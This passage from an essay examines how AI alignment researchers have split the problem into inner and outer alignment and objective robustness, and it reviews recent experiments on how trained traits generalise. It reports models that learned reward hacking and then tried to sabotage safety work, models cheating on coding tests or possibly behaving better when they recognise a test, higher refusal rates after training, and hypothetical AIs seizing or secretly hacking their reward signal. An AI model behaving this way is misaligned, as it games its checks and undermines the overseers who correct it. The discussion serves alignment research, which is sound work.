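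The two routes are closer than the graph suggests, because Shah's version also needs some way to tell what a system is trying to do. Its description of the system's goal doesn't have to be a utility function, or to hold in situations that will never come up.

Shah and Demski also disagreed about learning theory. Shah had said in a talk that he didn't expect formal work on it to be relevant. His main complaint about existing theories of neural networks was that they don't explain why networks generalize at all. A network that learns to read handwritten digits can also memorize the same images with random labels, so any explanation has to assume something about the real world. Demski was more optimistic, partly because of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy helped develop. It assumes that an agent can describe parts of the world usefully even if it can't model the whole.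 If the agent could earn a nontrivial reward by using some partial model, it eventually does at least that well. Shah came to accept that this assumption about the world was reasonable and that the theory could eventually help, but he didn't think the current work was making much progress on objective robustness.

### How trained traits spread

Recent experiments on language models bear more directly on the generalization-focused premise. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, starts from evidence that bad behavior learned in one area spreads to others. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, also misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward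 hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), then trained them in environments where it was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI measured the spread by fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. As expected, its scores on two health tests fell, by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three broader alignment tests also fell, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

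Their main experiment tested whether good behavior spreads too. They gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, one with only standard training data. For the other, they replaced 5% of the data with conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and rewarded the model for showing them. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its scores were better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and worse by a statistically significant margin on 3.

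In a stricter test, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain over the full set was 11.3 points. On programming tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating).

A control experiment shows that the choice of reward mattered. The researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. Evidently, the reward used in a small part of training can influence behavior far outside it. That supports the first of Demski's responses. It doesn't solve his problem of objectives that score everything in training identically, because these two rewards scored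 the same conversations differently.

How a behavior generalizes depends on the context in which a model learns it, as well as on which behavior is rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of misbehavior with a form of "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so later without the instruction.

The OpenAI evaluations may not have gone as far outside training as they appear to. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests with different subjects and formats may all draw on one tendency, such as honesty. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since a few broad traits would explain why training on one subject helps with others. Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognize tests and behave better in them. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations that used real usage data, which counts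 against the simplest version of this explanation, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't account for most of the effect, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused. But a refusal can be acceptable without being what the user wanted.

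The good behavior was also fairly hard to remove. After the same training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's scores on the three broader alignment tests fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. But the comparison model hadn't had any of this reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected the good behavior in a similar way.

These results make it much more plausible that developers can influence how behavior generalizes. They are weaker evidence for acceptability, which concerns how badly a system might behave in any situation it is likely to meet. A system with a higher average score can still behave very badly in some of those situations, and a score of 0.400 on the programming tasks is consistent with a lot of cheating.

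They also don't show that the models have mesa-objectives. The researchers favor the explanation that training selects or strengthens a persona, a character with stable traits that the model plays across many tasks. They report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic personas, and that pushing the activity along those directions made the model misbehave more on a wide range of tasks. These directions are close to what Demski meant by places in a network that represent goal content. But a persona can be dishonest or careless without maximizing anything, and the finding doesn't show whether the model also has a goal that it would pursue when the persona no longer served that goal.

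## Whether the exercise made the problem clearer

Suppose an online shop's code calculates sales tax in four places. To refactor it, a programmer might write a single tax function and have all four places use it. Customers pay the same amount as before, but the next time the tax rate changes, the programmer only has to edit one line. Programmers usually check a refactor by running the same tests before and after. If any total differs, the programmer has made a mistake.

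By this standard, Demski's posts weren't refactoring. Hubinger's definition allows a system with no mesa-objective to be intent aligned, but Demski's doesn't. Replacing correct generalization with acceptable generalization also means that one of the two routes leads to a weaker kind of alignment than before. But researchers had never agreed which statements about alignment a new vocabulary had to preserve, so there were no tests to check the changes against. Keeping all of those statements true would also have preserved any confused concepts behind them.

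The month before Demski's posts, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi published an essay on deconfusion, in which he credits Demski with suggesting the comparison to programming and refactoring. Shimi likens deconfusion to writing a function that you don't yet know how to write, where the finished function is the definition you end up with. Partway through, you may find that you need information the existing functions don't return, and you then have to refactor the layer underneath before you can go on.

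Demski was in roughly this position. He wanted to define intent alignment, but the existing terms gave him no way to talk about how well a system pursues its internal goal, so he added inner robustness. Shimi's essay also describes the trouble Demski started from. One of its examples of confusion is a "self motte-and-bailey", in which you change what a concept means from one thought to the next without noticing.

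Shimi thinks people always deconfuse something for a purpose, even if only curiosity, so it makes sense to ask whether they achieved it. He applied this test to his own work and gave up the title "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'" because his account had not yet made deconfusion easier. Demski wanted terms he could teach to beginners, and his shorter table probably helps with that. A more demanding use of his graph would be to help researchers decide what to work on.

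### A complete division can still be a bad one

One commenter on the second post doubted that the graph was a good way to divide the problem, because subgoals can be jointly sufficient without dividing it well. The commenter had the same worry about Hubinger's version. They thought each subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. In today's methods, these components include the training objective, the training data, the learning algorithm, the architecture and the network's initial parameters. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the architecture, algorithm and initial parameters. The commenter admitted that even this would require separating out some other problems first.

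The commenter reasoned that teams working on different subproblems shouldn't constantly be editing the same parts of the system, and that one team's solution shouldn't create problems for another.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes the related argument that dividing a problem lets its degrees of freedom add up instead of multiplying. A design with 20 yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰ combinations to search, or a little over a million. If the problem splits into two independent halves with ten choices each, there are only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048. But if the right choices in one half depend on the choices in the other, you lose most of the saving.

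Outer alignment can't be confined to one component, though it looks like the easiest property to confine that way. Suppose a network is learning to tell cats from dogs, and somebody swaps the two labels in the loss function. That is surely an outer alignment failure. Yet swapping the labels in the dataset instead would have produced exactly the same network, with the loss function unchanged. A critic elsewhere on the forum used label-swapping to argue that the objective, the data and any prior have to count as a single unit. Demski's on-distribution alignment handles this better because it considers the objective and the training data together. But it also covers the trained system's behavior, which depends on every component.

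Capability robustness and objective robustness overlap even more. The CoinRun researchers greatly improved their agent's objective robustness just by varying a small share of its training levels. More varied levels are also an obvious way to make an agent better at navigating, so a capabilities team and an objectives team would both want to edit them.

In a draft newsletter item posted in the discussion of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Shah had expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between these two kinds of robustness. He therefore preferred not to separate them as much as Hubinger did. CoinRun is some evidence against him, because the agent could still get past obstacles after the coin was moved, even though it no longer pursued its apparent goal. But CoinRun is a game in which only one object moved, and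 it's much less clear whether failures in more general systems will divide so neatly into the two kinds.

Demski replied that subproblems can be useful even when they don't correspond to parts of a solution. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. While working towards it, Scott Garrabrant listed smaller properties that such a method ought to have. He found systems with one of the properties, then systems with more and more of them, and eventually one with them all. That system treats probabilities as prices in a market and ensures that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. The other properties follow from that, so the system doesn't need a separate part for each one.

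Demski argued that achieving objective robustness by itself could be very useful, even with a method that doesn't fit anyone else's solutions, because it might inspire other methods. He agreed that the commenter's kind of division would obviously be better if anyone could find one.

The reply has some merit, but Garrabrant's properties were precise enough that he could prove whether a system had them. Nobody can do that with inner alignment, because nobody knows how to find a mesa-objective or exactly what it takes for one to be aligned. A list of targets is much less useful without a way to check whether a system meets them.

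### Builder and Breaker

Demski returned to the two routes in 2022, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The title refers to a research method from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In this method, an imaginary Builder proposes a plan and a Breaker looks for a case in which it fails. Demski treats this as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. Roughly, the Builder guards against missing a good plan, and the Breaker guards against accepting a bad one.

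Builder tries to argue for safety from a few explicit assumptions that are as plausible as possible. Each step must be sound, and the conclusion must be a meaningful guarantee. Breaker can attack an assumption or find a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. It is a good sign when Breaker's objections go from broad to minor, because a Breaker who could refute the whole plan would already have done so.

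Demski warned that people often misread Breaker's contributions as forecasts. Researchers often discuss "wireheading", where an AI trained on rewards takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its job. A newcomer might conclude that researchers expect this to happen. Demski claims only that feedback alone can't rule it out, because feedback that fits the intended goal also fits the goal of getting good feedback.

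Demski offered Hubinger's and Shah's plans as two examples of how subproblems might add up to a solution. Alignment researchers had a list of established subproblems, including reward hacking and inner alignment, but no specific plan that fitted them together. Someone who solved one in isolation couldn't be confident that the solution would be useful. He called both plans "extremely vague" and said they relied on conditions nobody knew how to achieve, but he thought they were still useful for showing which terms researchers most needed to clarify. A commenter agreed that the direction was promising, but felt that nobody had yet split alignment into even two fully separable problems in a way that lasted.

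The same post suggests a way to test the graph. Demski defines a plan's safety margin as, roughly, the number of confident assumptions that can fail without defeating the argument. If you have three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold, so the margin is 1. Completing both routes to alignment would still leave a margin of zero, because a single failure can block both. If the base objective is wrong on the training distribution, neither on-distribution alignment nor outer alignment holds, so both routes fail.

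Another commenter thought the method could mislead researchers, because Builder keeps adjusting to speculative dangers until the search has moved to "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example was an AI that first learns by imitation and then gets rewards for approaching diamonds. If it has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, it might learn to value diamonds and never develop a desire to manipulate the reward process. Breaker would object that basic reinforcement learning can't rule out such a desire. The commenter would rather find out, partly by experiment, which training conditions produce it.

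Demski answered that Builder can make this argument. The game doesn't have to be about the worst case, because Builder can argue that a plan will *probably* work and state the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely. He acknowledged that people might treat counterexamples as decisive, but was inclined to blame how he applied the method rather than the method itself.

The objection has some merit when applied to Demski's own graph. He left out the arrow from intent alignment and robustness to behavioral alignment because of one counterexample, a kind of system he thought would be strange. Drawing the arrow and labeling it with the assumption that such systems don't occur would have been more informative. He already did much the same for his pseudo-equivalences.

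### Which confusions went away

The posts helped most with the word "intent". *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* showed that Hubinger's definition differed from ordinary usage, and after that anyone using the term could at least say which meaning they had in mind. Demski and Shah also found that Demski's working definition of objective robustness was wrong for Shah's approach, and they fixed it within one comment thread. Shah said that adding the pseudo-equivalences made the graph a much more accurate picture of his views, which is good evidence that the change helped, since the graph is partly about what he thinks.

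jbkjr "pretty strongly" endorsed the graph too, but while mentally replacing Demski's definition of intent alignment with a broader one, on which a system is intent aligned if what it is actually trying to do matches what people want. So two people could agree on the diagram and mean different things by one of its central boxes. At least jbkjr said so openly, which Soares would presumably count as progress.

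Demski deliberately left "aligned" undefined, though the word appears in his original definitions of six of the nine properties. His revision of objective robustness reduced that to five by using "acceptably" instead, which he also left undefined. Vagueness is harmless if an argument doesn't depend on the details. Demski's example was the quantilizer, a proposed AI that picks at random from, say, the top 10% of the actions a trusted source might take, rather than choosing the best action it can find. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great, whatever "harm" means. The graph has no result like this. Its first step relies on alignment being transitive, and whether that's true depends on the definition Demski left out.

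Demski knowingly left some distinctions out. He thought that including more of them could have made the graph three times as big, and that a graph like this quickly loses value as it grows. He also wasn't very committed to his terminology, and asked for feedback to use in a longer write-up, whose first major section would resemble the second post. The write-up doesn't seem to have appeared. He found both routes "a bit doomed", so he may have thought other work was more worthwhile than refining the graph.

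### The terms since 2021

Demski came to feel that he really meant objective robustness when he said "the inner alignment problem", and he found it unfortunate that the official definition covered only mesa-optimizers. jbkjr wished everyone would agree to broaden the definition, but used the narrow one to avoid adding to the confusion.

Other people on the forum had the same argument. One side wanted the broad sense of "inner alignment failure", which doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. Another participant deferred to Hubinger's narrow definition but doubted that optimizers and non-optimizers are clearly different, since any AI that does a task well is in some sense optimizing for it. On that view, it's hard to think of a generalization error that isn't an inner alignment failure, and the term stops being useful. A later post proposed new terms, mainly to try to find out what everyone else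 meant by the old ones.

The term "goal misgeneralization" avoids some of this. It describes a failure that researchers can produce in a game and measure, whether or not the agent has a mesa-objective. It most closely matches a failure of objective robustness, one of Demski's nine properties. But the name came from Shah and the CoinRun team, and there's no sign that Demski's graph influenced it.

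Alex Turner sharply criticized the inner/outer split in his 2022 post *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. According to a 2023 summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), he rejects a strategy in which developers capture what they want very precisely in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. He thinks each step adds a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

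Turner's most interesting argument draws on shard theory, which Turner favors. According to the theory, human values are themselves inner alignment failures. The brain has reward circuits, but parents who love their children care about the children, and would refuse a drug that produced the same reward without them. If that's right, the only process known to have produced human-compatible values didn't align minds with their reward signal, and insisting on perfect inner alignment rules that process out.

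But humans are a single example, and nobody knows how much of the result depends on details of the brain that AI training doesn't copy. Turner also says that the criticism doesn't apply equally to every version of the split. It barely weakens Demski's graph, which doesn't treat inner and outer alignment as necessary. An and-or graph can include another route to intent alignment, one that gives a system good goals without making them match the base objective. Turner thanks Demski, Hubinger and Shah in the post, but that doesn't show that the graph influenced the argument.

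Another forum writer called the split an excellent starting point but described a case where improving one half makes things worse. In it, an AI with a built-in reward system and a learned sense of which plans are worth pursuing thinks of secretly hacking that reward system. The hack really would bring more reward, so an update that makes the thought more attractive also makes the AI's judgments about reward more accurate, which improves its inner alignment. Nobody would want that update, and Demski's graph can explain why, because a reward that favors hacking isn't outer aligned. But a team assigned only to inner alignment would count the update as a success.

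Some recent work starts from generalization instead. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment depends on understanding how structure in the training data shapes structure in the trained model. Two networks can do equally well on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on other inputs. Standard tests therefore can't give enough assurance about widely deployed, general-purpose systems. The OpenAI experiments on beneficial traits also examine how training in one area affects behavior in others. Both papers are closer to Shah's side of the graph than to Hubinger's, though two papers are too few to establish which vocabulary the field prefers.

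The 2025 argument also makes Demski's problem with objective robustness worse. Training scores can fail to determine which network you get, as well as which objective the designers meant.
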